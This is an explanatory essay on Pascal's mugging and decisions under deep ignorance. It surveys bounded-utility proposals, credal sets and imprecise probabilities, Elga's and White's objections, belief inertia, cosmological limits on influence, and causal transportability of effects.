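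Other proposals in the thread limit utility less directly. One commenter reported a suggestion by Michael Vassar that any number of identical lives should count as one life. Only finitely many different human lives are possible, so this would impose a limit, though perhaps a vast one. Wei Dai proposed weighting each person by how simply a program can pick them out within their universe. The weights of all the people in a universe would then add up to no more than the universe's prior. This limits the difference much as the leverage penalty does, but it makes the agent care less about each person in a large crowd, while the leverage penalty makes the agent doubt its power over them. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Wei Dai conceded that this was a serious problem, but answered that the arrow would also raise the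 value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost the same factor.

These proposals can all make the zero-data difference small, but none makes it zero without a symmetric prior. They also all require the agent to value people differently than it would by simply counting lives.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan want to keep both unbounded utility and ordinary decision theory. In their dialogue, Pascal first tries to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) of being kept, and gives the mugger a probability of 1/2^x of making that promise. The expected number of days, summed over all values of x, is then tiny. But the mugger introduces his Boss, who says that for a promise of x days there will be 2^x muggers silently promising the same. Each term of the sum is now x/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), which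 approaches one millionth instead of zero as x grows, so the total is infinite.

Pascal can make the total finite again by choosing a probability that falls faster as the number of people grows. When the mugger asks what reason he has for the new function, other than wanting to keep his wallet, Pascal can't think of one. Hanson's argument at least provides such a reason, because it concerns how many people can be in control, not Pascal's money.

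A stranger then offers another answer. If someone might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for handing over his wallet, someone else might give him the same reward for keeping it. The mugger mentioned only the first possibility. According to the stranger, every remote reward for paying has an equally probable and equally valuable counterpart for not paying, so Pascal can ignore both. But he shouldn't ignore every small probability. A frivolous drive is slightly more likely to make the climate worse than better, and standing near a mugger makes a blow to the head more likely, so neither risk has such a counterpart.

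If the counterparts match exactly, this proposal reduces the remote part of the zero-data difference to zero, while the other proposals only limit its size. But the argument for an exact match again relies on the principle of indifference, treating the two sets of rewards as equal in expected value because Pascal has no reason to rank one above the other. The stranger concedes that if the sets aren't equal, Pascal should perhaps accept the offer. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky denied that such possibilities would balance exactly unless some mathematical requirement forced them to.

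The stranger also says that Pascal can discount an infinite series of possibilities if he can match it one-to-one with another series. The example with rescues and slaughters shows that this isn't enough, because we can match the same two series in different ways and get different totals. Hiller and Hasan can avoid this problem if paying and not paying give Pascal exactly the same chance of each reward. The two acts then offer the same gamble and differ only in whether he keeps his wallet, so he keeps it. But this slightly weakens their claim that ordinary decision theory is sufficient, since both expected utilities might be infinite and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

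### Planning for bad estimates

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks whether Pascal could protect himself by admitting that he is bad at estimating tiny probabilities. In another continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld proposes that Pascal decide in advance how to treat any muggers he meets.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger. The evidence supports a probability of 10^−16 that the first kind is honest, and 10^−20 for the second. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he should plan with the average, about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he estimates. Keeping his wallet is worth one day of happy life. Every mugger asks Pascal for his estimate, then offers a reward that makes the deal look 50% better than keeping the wallet.

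If Pascal estimates 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average probability, that offer is worth only 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he estimates 10^−20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth more than 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept. He should therefore turn away muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially untrustworthy, which he himself finds bizarre. This happens because a very low estimate is more likely to be too low.

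Russell also gives a reason to expect overestimates. Suppose the true probability is 10^−15, and Pascal is equally likely to estimate 10^−16, 10^−15 or 10^−14. His errors are symmetric in powers of ten, but his average estimate is 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times too high. Planning for such errors can protect him from moderately generous offers. But it always changes the expected utility by a finite factor, so accepting a large enough offer still has higher expected utility than refusing it.

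With Russell's correction, therefore, the zero-data difference is not zero and cannot be relied on to be small. A zero-data agent also has no evidence to misjudge, so it can make mistakes only in calculating its prior. If it knows that its calculations do not indicate whether rescue or slaughter is more probable, it has no better estimate to replace them with.

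## What if ignorance gives no exact probabilities at all?

A zero-data agent can compute an expected-utility difference from its prior, but that prior may reflect only its designer's choice. One response is to deny that ignorance this deep supports any single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of the chance that global temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Nobody's evidence seems precise enough to support a degree of belief of 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Much smaller gaps matter in the keyboard case, where a mismatch of 10^−46 between two probabilities was worth 10,000 lives.

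A *credal set* is a set of probability functions that together represent a belief state too indefinite for a single function to represent. When the agent learns something, it updates every function in the set by Bayes' theorem. The agent is definitely more confident in one claim than in another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* explains the motivation for imprecise probabilities with three urns of a hundred marbles each. You know that the first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white ones. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown proportion, and you know nothing about the colors in the third. The probability that a marble drawn at random from the first urn is black is 1/2. The principle of indifference also gives 1/2 for the second urn, as if not knowing the proportion were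 the same as knowing that it is even. For the third urn, the principle's answer depends on how you list the colors, as it did for the book.

The philosopher James Joyce thinks the trouble with the second and third urns comes from demanding a single number, since any exact number would go beyond the evidence. On his view, a rational agent's credal set contains all and only the probability functions compatible with its evidence.

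### Symmetric beliefs and belief in symmetry

McCabe had no reason to think typing was more likely to save people than to kill them, and concluded that the two were equally likely. De Cooman and Miranda (2008) argue in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry* that this inference confuses two states of mind.

Suppose someone will toss a coin that you know nothing about. It might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. You can have gamble *a*, which wins you one euro on heads and costs you one on tails, or gamble *b*, which does the reverse. You have no reason to prefer either gamble, so you are undecided. Now suppose you know that the coin and the tossing mechanism are perfectly symmetrical. You then have a positive reason to treat the gambles as equal, and you would swap one for the other for any extra payment, however small. De Cooman and Miranda call this indifference. A single probability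 function that treats heads and tails alike must give each probability 1/2 in both situations, so it can't represent the difference between being undecided and being indifferent.

A credal set, which is a set of probability functions, can represent ignorance without giving exact probabilities. For a coin toss, the set is *weakly invariant* if exchanging heads and tails in all its members gives back the same set, and *strongly invariant* if the exchange leaves each member unchanged. The set of all functions that give heads a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is weakly invariant, because the exchange turns 0.3 into 0.7 and 0.7 into 0.3. It is not strongly invariant, because that requires every member to give heads a probability of exactly 1/2. The two conditions are equivalent when the set has just one member.

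A set built from the priors of machines U and V is weakly invariant, because exchanging "saved" and "killed" turns each prior into the other. But typing is better by 2^99 lives under one prior and worse by 2^99 lives under the other. To get zero under every prior in the set, the agent has to believe that the chances really are balanced. McCabe described a lack of reasons on either side, which supports only the weaker condition.

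This argument helps an agent only if the set of priors is itself the agent's belief state, rather than a record of its uncertainty about which exact prior is correct. If the set only lists candidates for the correct prior, de Cooman and Miranda accept that the contrast disappears. Symmetric evidence would then require the correct prior to be symmetric, so every candidate would have to be symmetric too, and the difference would be zero.

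### How wide the set should be

Weak invariance permits many sets, including the one that contains only the even distribution. To find which one represents complete ignorance, de Cooman and Miranda start with two principles from the statistician Peter Walley. The *Symmetry Principle* requires that relabeling the possibilities leave the set unchanged. The *Embedding Principle* requires that the lowest probability the set gives to an event not depend on which other possibilities the agent has listed.

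For a finite list of possibilities, the two principles together leave only one set. Take the book of unknown color, and let L be the lowest probability that any member of the set gives to red. If the list has n colors, the Symmetry Principle requires each to have the same lowest probability. The probabilities in any one member add up to 1, so L is at most 1/n. But the Embedding Principle requires L to stay the same as the list grows, so L must be zero. The same reasoning applies to a group of colors, because a long enough list contains as many separate groups of that size as we like. The lowest probability of "not red" is therefore also zero, so some member gives red a probability of 1. The same is true of every other color. De Cooman and Miranda also assume that the set includes all mixtures of its members, so it contains every possible probability function on the list.

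This set avoids the problem that the principle of indifference had in the book example, because the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1 whether the list has two colors or five.

De Cooman and Miranda reach the same set from a *Strong Symmetry Principle*, which also allows replacements that turn every possibility into the same one. Suppose the agent accepts a gamble that loses money if the book is red. If every color is replaced with red, the gamble becomes a certain loss, which the principle would require the agent to accept. A rational agent must therefore refuse any gamble that could lose. This argument is short, but the principle requires more than the Embedding Principle does and is hard to accept, since an agent that knows every color has become red is no longer ignorant of the color.

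On the widest set, the agent prefers one gamble to another only if it yields at least as much in every case and more in some. De Cooman and Miranda call this the *Revised Principle of Insufficient Reason*. It gives McCabe no reason to prefer typing or refraining, because typing kills people on one hypothesis and saves them on another, but it doesn't make the two acts equally good.

In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher John Norton argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He accepts the principle of indifference and the principle that redescribing the possibilities should not change a state of ignorance. Together, these require the same degree of belief in "red", in "green" and in "red or green". Probabilities can't meet this requirement, because the probability of "red or green" is the sum of the other two, so the three could be equal only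 if they were all zero. Norton blames the contradiction on the assumption that degrees of belief must add up like probabilities, whereas philosophers usually blame the principle of indifference. He instead assigns a single value, meaning "ignorance", to every claim that might be either true or false.

Norton's "ignorance" value is not a number, so it can't be multiplied by 10^50 lives in the formula for the expected-utility difference. The widest credal set also gives "red" and "red or green" the same range, 0 to 1. But every probability function in the set makes "red or green" at least as likely as "red", a comparison that Norton's value leaves out.

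### Adding one life

An agent that knows some physics may be less ignorant than this. Suppose 10^50 remote people are at stake, and typing changes the chance of saving them by somewhere between −10^−30 and +10^−30. Each value in this range comes from some member of the agent's credal set. Multiplying by 10^50 gives an expected-utility difference between −10^20 and +10^20 lives. The range is symmetric around zero, but the difference is undetermined, because typing raises expected utility under some members and lowers it under others.

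Suppose that typing also saves one person in the next room for certain. If the difference had been exactly zero, it would now be +1, and the agent should type. With the credal set, the difference now ranges from −10^20 + 1 to 10^20 + 1, so it is still positive on some members and negative on others. The extra life changes the ranking only for members on which typing lowers the remote chance by no more than 10^−50, which make up about one part in 2 × 10^20 of the range.

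De Cooman and Miranda's definitions explain why a small improvement to one act settles the case of indifference but not the undetermined case. An agent is indifferent between two acts if every member of its set gives them the same expected utility, so any improvement to one act makes it better on every member. To settle the undetermined case, typing would have to save more than 10^20 people for certain, far more than have ever lived.

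If every member of the set instead includes the strict form of the leverage penalty and a complexity penalty, the remote difference stays within one life in either direction, so saving two people for certain would settle the matter. Remote people can therefore leave an agent undecided only if some of the probabilities it considers permissible give them a lot of weight. A forum post, *Should you go with your best guess?*, suggests that indeterminate beliefs may matter a great deal to people who care about the remote effects of their acts.

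### What the agent may do

An agent that can't say which act is better still has to do something. The rule called *maximality* permits any act unless another act is better on every member of the credal set. In the example, it permits both typing and leaving the keyboard alone, with or without the person in the next room.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is a little stricter than maximality. An act must have the highest expected utility on at least one member, and must also meet further conditions that depend on the agent's values. Without those further conditions, Levi's rule gives the same answer as maximality here, but the two can differ when there is a third option. Suppose the agent could also type a second string whose remote effect is always the opposite of the first string's, and that leaving the keyboard alone now results in one local death. On every member, at least one of the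 strings has an expected utility of zero or more, so leaving the keyboard alone is never the best option and Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality permits it because neither string has a higher expected utility on every member.

Under worst-case rules, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any member gives each act, then chooses the act for which this minimum is highest. If leaving the keyboard alone certainly has no remote effect, its minimum is zero. The minimum for typing is −10^20, or −10^20 + 1 if typing saves someone next door. Both are below zero, so these rules imply that the agent should leave the keyboard alone, even when that means letting the person next door die.

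But the answer depends on more than the range of the difference. Suppose the expected remote effect of typing, and likewise of leaving the keyboard alone, can be anything from −5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^19 lives, whatever the other act's effect is. The difference still runs from −10^20 to 10^20. But now the minimum remote effects are equal, so the effect on the person next door settles the choice, and the agent should type.

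| Belief state and rule | No local effect | Typing also saves one local life |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference of zero, highest expected utility | Either act | Type |
| Credal set, maximality | Either act | Either act |
| Credal set, worst case, only typing has uncertain remote effects | Leave the keyboard alone | Leave the keyboard alone |
| Credal set, worst case, both acts equally uncertain | Either act | Type |

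If we are equally uncertain about both acts, the worst-case rule gives McCabe the practical result he wanted without a prior that makes the difference zero. But the match between the two acts' minimums has to be very exact, as it did for mirror hypotheses. If the minimum for typing were lower by one part in a million, the gap would be 5 × 10^13 lives, and the effect on the person next door would no longer influence the choice.

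### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule of choice for credal sets is acceptable. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A costs you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 if it is false. Bet B wins you $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Someone offers you A and then immediately offers you B. You know about both offers in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about H won't change in between. Accepting both bets earns you $5 whether or not H is true, so Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

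An agent with a single probability for H never has to refuse both bets. Bet A is favorable if that probability is below 60%, and Bet B is favorable if it is above 40%, so at least one is always favorable. But if the agent's probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality then permits the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, and a worst-case rule requires it to.

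The same argument applies to remote lives. Suppose one button has the same uncertain remote effect as typing and also saves one local person. A second has exactly the opposite remote effect and saves another local person. Pressing both saves two people and changes nothing for anyone else, but maximality permits the agent to press neither.

The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, which is 45% in Elga's example. It would then accept at least one of the bets, but it would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. The range was wide because the evidence supports no exact probability, and Elga finds an exact price just as suspicious. For the keyboard, the midpoint of a symmetric range is zero, so the midpoint rule would bring back the principle of indifference.

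Elga also considers rules that connect the agent's choices over time. Under one rule, refusing Bet A removes from the set the probabilities that would have favored accepting it. By the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although wearing it is no evidence about the weather. Under other rules, an agent that refuses Bet A must plan to accept Bet B, or must avoid refusing both. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same possible gains and losses whether or not she refused Bet A, so he thinks the same choices about Bet B must be rational for her in both cases.

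Defenders of credal sets have answered Elga's objection in several ways. Levi accepted the consequence and saw no obligation to use the same permissible probabilities in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about which sequences of choices are rational. Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against him in *Unsharp sharpness*. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that the objection fails if we understand an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness.

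The answer seems to depend mainly on whether the agent chooses one bet at a time or a whole plan. If it compares plans, accepting both bets does better than refusing both under every probability function in the set, so even maximality rules out refusing both. Elga's challenge is to explain why the agent should still follow its plan once Bet A has passed. The challenge is fair, but outside artificial examples nobody is likely to find a second act that exactly reverses whatever typing does to the remote people.

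If Elga is right, the agent must have one prior, but his argument doesn't determine whether to take it from U or from V, so McCabe's question remains open. Elga says explicitly that different exact probabilities might be permissible on the same evidence.

### White's painted coin

Roger White's *Evidential symmetry and mushy credence* (2010) gives another argument against credal sets. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim p is true, and your probabilities for it run from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether p is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. He writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

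If p is true, "p" is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads, and if p is false, it landed tails. You must now be exactly as confident in heads as in p. A member of your set that assigned p a probability of x before the toss still does, and it now assigns the same probability to heads. Your belief about a coin you know to be fair has spread from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not p" had come up.

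This can lead you to refuse a good bet. Before looking at the coin, you should be willing to pay $1 for a ticket worth $3 if the coin landed heads, since the expected profit is 50 cents. After looking, your expected profit ranges from −$1 to $2. Under a worst-case rule, you should then refuse the ticket, whichever word you saw.

White thinks you should have given p a probability of 1/2 from the start. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, develops the puzzle using Bas van Fraassen's principle that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. You know before looking that your credence in heads will spread out, so by this principle it should be spread out already, even though you know the coin is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept exact credences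 in this case.

A defender can reply that the word on the coin is real information, because it tells you that heads and p are either both true or both false. You know nothing about p, whereas before you looked, your only information about heads was that the toss was fair. This makes the spread less mysterious, but looking still has a drawback.

Any exact probability for p avoids the spread. If you had started with 0.6, you would give heads 0.6 after seeing "p" and 0.4 after seeing "not p", and these average out to 1/2. So the puzzle is an argument for having some exact probability, but it doesn't favor 1/2 over any other. McCabe needs 1/2 when p is the claim that typing saves the people and the only alternative is that typing kills them.

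### Sets that cannot learn

The widest set also makes it hard to learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your probabilities for heads run from 0 to 1. You then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair, but some members of the set barely change. One starts with a probability of 0.91 for heads, weighted as if it were based on 36,400 heads and 3,600 tails. The 1,000 tosses lower it only to 36,900/41,000, or 0.9. Vallinder shows that for any value between 0 and 1 and any finite series of tosses, some member ends up with that value. The range therefore never shrinks, a problem known as *belief inertia*.

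Joyce accepts this result for the coin. He writes that you "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how the data should change your beliefs.

Vallinder replies that on Joyce's view the problem affects almost everything. An agent that has observed nothing must begin with every probability function compatible with no evidence. We can require it to believe a claim to degree x if it learns that the claim's objective chance is x, but the agent still won't know which chances are likely. It can't rely on physical symmetry either, because it can't infer that an evenly weighted coin is fair without first knowing that, for instance, the time of day makes no difference, and knowing that takes observation. So for every claim that might be either true or false, the agent starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, and in most cases evidence never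 narrows it.

This is a serious objection to giving a zero-data agent the widest set. The added-life test relies on the assumption that typing would certainly save the person next door, but an agent with the widest set could never become confident of that, however many similar rescues it had watched. It would be as undecided about pulling a child out of a pond as about typing QWERTYUIOP. McCabe wanted ordinary reasons to decide the matter, but an agent with the widest set has none.

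An agent can learn if the set is narrower. Suppose each member starts with the equivalent of two earlier tosses, split in any way between heads and tails, not necessarily in whole numbers. The probabilities of heads on the first toss still cover the whole range between 0 and 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probabilities of heads on the next toss all lie between 500/1,002 and 502/1,002, or about 0.499 and 0.501. The agent can thus be as ignorant as possible about the first toss and still learn, so long as the set leaves out members that barely respond to the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

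But the agent had no evidence for leaving those members out. Vallinder concludes that avoiding inertia requires a largely subjective choice of starting set, which removes much of the advantage of using a set instead of a single prior. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it thought of a new possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

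For the keyboard, a partly subjective set may be good enough. One such set contains the universal priors of all machines that can run U's programs with at most d extra bits, and whose programs U can run with at most d extra bits. Each of these priors predicts observations almost as well as U's prior in the long run, so the agent can learn about coins, ponds and children. If d is at least c, the length of the instruction that exchanges "saved" and "killed", the set also contains V's prior. In the example with 2^400 people, typing is better under one of these two priors and worse under the other, so the difference is undetermined.

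The designer still has to choose U and d, but the verdict in this example is the same for every d from c upwards. No observation can bring U and V to agree. With the coin, this inertia was a defect because the agent ignored a thousand tosses. Here the agent has no relevant evidence to ignore, since evidence can narrow the range for typing only by favoring some members over others, and only where they disagree about something the agent can observe.

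## What could count as evidence that an act affects people no one can observe?

Any evidence of how typing affects people no one can observe has to be indirect. It might come from laws that apply to them as well as to us, from studies of how typing affects other people, or from someone who claims to know. An agent weighing this evidence has to distinguish whether typing affects those people at all from whether it makes things better or worse for them, because very strong evidence on one question can be no evidence on the other.

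### Influence without direction

If evidence that typing matters is equally likely whether typing saves people or kills them, it doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of those two hypotheses. Such evidence can't create a reason to prefer typing or not typing, but it can strengthen one the agent already has. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that typing has no effect on N remote people, and gives 1.1% to the hypothesis that typing saves them and 0.9% to the hypothesis that typing kills them. It then observes something a thousand times more likely if typing matters, in either direction, than if it doesn't. The agent is now about 95% sure that typing matters, and the expected-utility difference in favor of typing has risen nearly 48-fold, from 0.002N lives to about 0.095N.

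Chaotic processes, such as the weather, can provide evidence that an act affects people no one can observe, because tiny differences at the start grow until they decide the outcome. A simple mathematical example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping anything before the decimal point each time. Two starting numbers that differ by 10^−15 bear no visible resemblance after about fifty steps. Suppose that N people live if the number after a hundred steps is above 1/2 and die if it is below, and that typing adds 10^−15 to the starting number. For about 80% of starting numbers, typing then changes whether they live. To know whether it saves or kills them, the agent would have to know the starting number to about thirty decimal places.

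If an agent knows the number only to within a millionth, and its probabilities rise and fall steadily around its best estimate, the chances of survival it assigns to the two acts differ by less than 10^−24. With 10^30 people at stake, the expected number of survivors differs by less than a million. After another hundred steps it differs by far less than one, and the difference approaches zero as the process continues.

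This result depends on the agent's probabilities being smooth. Two other probability functions could place the number within the same millionth, with one concentrated on the very narrow bands of starting numbers for which typing saves everyone and the other on the bands for which typing kills everyone. If the agent's credal set includes both, the difference is undetermined. People have some reason to leave such functions out, since they have seen dice and roulette wheels behave much as smooth probabilities predict, but an agent that has never seen a die doesn't have that reason.

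### Laws that reach past the horizon

Tested laws can also supply a direction. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) ends with a spaceship that leaves for a distant supercluster of galaxies at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will have carried them too far away for any message to come back. He asks whether the launch is worthwhile for the sake of the people who will live there, or whether we should think the ship "blips out of existence" on the way.

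Yudkowsky's argument begins with a photon sent into empty space. After some point, nobody here can interact with it, even in principle. To say that it then disappears, we would need an extra law, which would make our theory longer. Adding photons or galaxies doesn't make the theory longer, because a program that describes how one galaxy behaves needs no more code to run a billion of them. Yudkowsky calls the surviving photon an *implied invisible*, because its survival follows from equations we believe and have tested many times. A monster that eats the photon once it is out of sight would be an *additional invisible*, because the equations don't imply it.

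Suppose a rule that deletes everything at the horizon adds 30 bits to the program for physics. A simplicity prior then makes survival about a billion times as probable as deletion. Observations do not affect this ratio, because both programs predict the same experiences for everyone who stays behind. A designer could also choose a reference machine on which the deletion rule adds no bits.

But the colony case depends much less on that choice than the keyboard case did. If the ship vanishes, the launch does the colonists neither good nor harm, so giving deletion a probability of one half only halves the expected benefit. The launch would be harmful only if some law turned good lives into bad ones beyond the horizon, and nothing in known physics suggests one. We can also work out from physics and biology what the colonists will need. If we pack seeds that grow in the soil they will find, we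 have a reason to think we are helping them and not merely changing their lives.

Someone who thinks the universe ends at the horizon expects exactly the same experiences as someone who doesn't, but the two may disagree about whether to launch a ship that would cross it. One commenter saw no point in the argument because the expected experiences are the same. *The Fabric of Real Things* treats the claim that the ship survives as meaningful even though no one can check it, and calls it "true, but not testable".

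Yudkowsky admitted that exotic cases might break his principle in theory. He imagined undetectable demons who will torture 3^^^3 victims if you ever say the word "Niblick", which is McCabe's example with a different word. No tested equation implies the demons, so Yudkowsky advises leaving them at their "unaltered prior probability", which means the agent still has only the prior it started with.

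### What we can see and what we can change

Nobody has launched such a ship, but its passengers' situation would not be unusual. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) used the standard cosmological model to work out which parts of the universe we can observe and which we can affect. The distances below are present-day distances between galaxies.

| Limit | Distance from Earth, in billions of light years |
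|---|---|
| Farthest place from which a traveller sent now could report back | about 8 |
| Farthest place that anything we do now can affect | 16.5 |
| Farthest place we can observe now | 46.4 |
| Farthest place we could ever observe from here | 62.9 |
| Farthest place our descendants could ever observe by travelling | 79.4 |

The limit on what we can see differs from the limit on what we can affect because the two depend on different stretches of time. Light that reaches us now may have been travelling since the Big Bang, and it crossed much of its route while the universe was small. Light that leaves now has to cross space that is expanding faster and faster. A ray that set out at the Big Bang and travelled forever would cover 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, and the remaining 16.5 billion is the farthest that light leaving now can reach.

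Ord estimates that we can observe about 400 billion galaxies and affect about 20 billion, but only about 2 billion are close enough for someone to go there and send back a report. So for roughly nine in ten of the galaxies we can still affect, nobody on Earth could ever learn the result. We can already see these galaxies as they were long ago, which gives us evidence about the places, but we could never observe any people our acts affect there. The number of galaxies we can affect also falls by about three a year, on Ord's figures. Bamonti (2024) writes in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* that, on the standard model, every system not bound to ours by gravity will eventually cross the horizon, after which we can gather no new data about it.

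Physics can also provide evidence that an act has no influence. On Ord's model, nothing we do now can affect anyone more than 16.5 billion light years away, so our choice between any two acts makes no difference to those people. (Some philosophers think that correlation with distant agents can matter even without influence, but that is a separate dispute.) Influence may be negligible even within that limit. Ord notes that today's television broadcasts will travel to the edge, though they may be too faint to detect there. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) also distinguishes possible from significant influences, in this case on us. Light sets the limit of what could have affected our region, but the significant influences came from much slower matter and its local gravity.

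The exact limits depend on a theory that may change. Ord assumes that dark energy, whatever is making the expansion accelerate, has a constant density. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which measures cosmic distances, has since produced some evidence against this. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the preference for changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data are included. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) treats the result as important, with the caveat "if this result holds up". Ord had already considered such a change. Some kinds of dark energy would still leave us able to affect only a finite number of galaxies, while others would make the future of the universe remarkably different. So an agent may be wrong about which people it can affect, and correct the mistake, without observing any of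 them.

### Carrying an effect to people nobody has studied

To find out whether a medicine or a policy will help someone, we usually study some people and apply the result to others, because we can rarely work out the answer directly from the laws of physics. The study has to measure the effect of intervening, which can be very different from a correlation.

Suppose a treatment has no effect, but old people seek it more often than young people do. Half of the old die, and a tenth of the young. If 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated are old, 42% of the treated die and only 18% of the untreated. The correlation makes the treatment look deadly, even though giving it to someone doesn't change their chance of dying.

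In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) represent the distinction with equations. Each variable in their models has an equation that determines it from its causes. To represent an intervention, they replace the treatment's equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among those who happen to get treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone imposes x. An agent that wants to know what its typing causes needs the second probability, which it can't calculate from correlations without causal assumptions.

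Their main question is when an effect measured in one population holds in another. Suppose researchers run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where z is age, the sum runs over all ages, and the asterisk marks New York. In words, we take the effect that the experiment found at each age and average it using New York's ages. We don't need an experiment in New York, but we do need to know how old its people are.

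The calculation can go wrong if the researchers recorded skill in the local language instead of age. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn the language younger, but it needs adjusting if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can be identical in the two cases, so researchers need to know why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust the result.

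They make such knowledge explicit by drawing a diagram of causes and adding an arrow wherever the two populations might work differently. Leaving out an arrow is a substantive claim that the mechanism there is the same. Adding an arrow to every variable means we have no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, and then nothing learned in one applies to the other. They complain that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since an explicit assumption invites criticism.

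Now apply this to the colony. Suppose the ship can carry a drug that raises one type of person's chance of survival by 0.3 and lowers another type's by 0.1. If a share q of the colonists' descendants belong to the type it harms, the average effect is

0.3 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × q = 0.3 − 0.4q.

The drug's average effect on survival is positive if q, the share of people belonging to the type it harms, is below 75% and negative if q is above 75%. In a trial on Earth where q was 20%, the drug would have raised survival by 0.22 on average. Among descendants beyond the horizon for whom q is 90%, it would lower survival by 0.06. Although the trial was perfectly accurate, someone who applied its average to these descendants would get the sign of the effect wrong.

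An agent with a single probability function can use the share it expects. If it expects 50%, the drug adds 0.1 to each person's chance of survival, and the agent should pack it. If the agent's credal set allows any share from 0 to 100%, the average effect ranges from −0.1 to +0.3, so the difference is undetermined.

If the drug instead raises survival by 0.3 for one type and 0.1 for the other, the average effect lies between 0.1 and 0.3 whatever the share of each type. Because both effects are positive, the agent knows that the drug raises average survival among the descendants without knowing how many of them will be of each type. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, so that we need no data from the target. Here the effect on each type is directly transportable.

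This still assumes that the drug works the same way over there. Suppose the agent gives that assumption a probability of m and thinks that, if it is false, the drug might kill everyone who takes it and would otherwise have lived. In the worst case, the drug raises survival by only 0.1 if it works as before and lowers it by 1 if it doesn't. Packing it is then better on every member of the agent's credal set only if m is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the agent instead thinks that a changed mechanism would be as likely to help as to harm, and by as much, any positive m is enough. This again relies on the principle of indifference, but only for the cases in which the mechanism fails.

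No such study exists for McCabe's keystrokes. No one has typed letters in one population and counted the lives saved, so there is no measured effect to apply to another population. We also don't know enough about how the simulation works to justify leaving an arrow out of the causal diagram.

### Could the mugger's words be evidence of nothing?

The mugger at least offers information about what he will do. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the mugger's words were some evidence, but that they might be weak enough to make the problem much less forceful. Yudkowsky replied that nothing could be that weak.

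The forum post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* puts an upper limit on how strong they could be. Hearing the request multiplies the probability that paying saves N beings by

P(request | paying saves them) / P(request).

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1 divided by the probability of hearing the request at all. At a philosophy conference, where people make such requests as a joke, that probability might be above 1%, so the factor would be below 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the idea, the factor would be at most a few billion. The post concludes that anyone whose prior is high enough to make them pay the mugger should also give money to strangers who haven't asked for it.

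That conclusion is based only on the chance that paying saves people. Before a stranger makes any request, giving them money might be as likely to kill N people as to save them, and if so, there is no reason to give. A request can then create a difference between the two chances by raising either one by any factor, however small.

The mugger's words can give the agent a reason to pay even if they make the mugger's powers less believable. Suppose 10^50 lives are at stake, and the agent assigns a prior of 10^−40 both to the hypothesis that paying saves them and to the hypothesis that paying kills them. Suppose also that the agent has a 10% chance overall of hearing these words, mostly from jokers and frauds, but a 2% chance if paying saves people and a 1% chance if paying kills them. Hearing the words lowers the probability of the first hypothesis to 2 × 10^−41 and of the second to 10^−41.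 The expected-utility difference then goes from zero to a billion lives in favor of paying.

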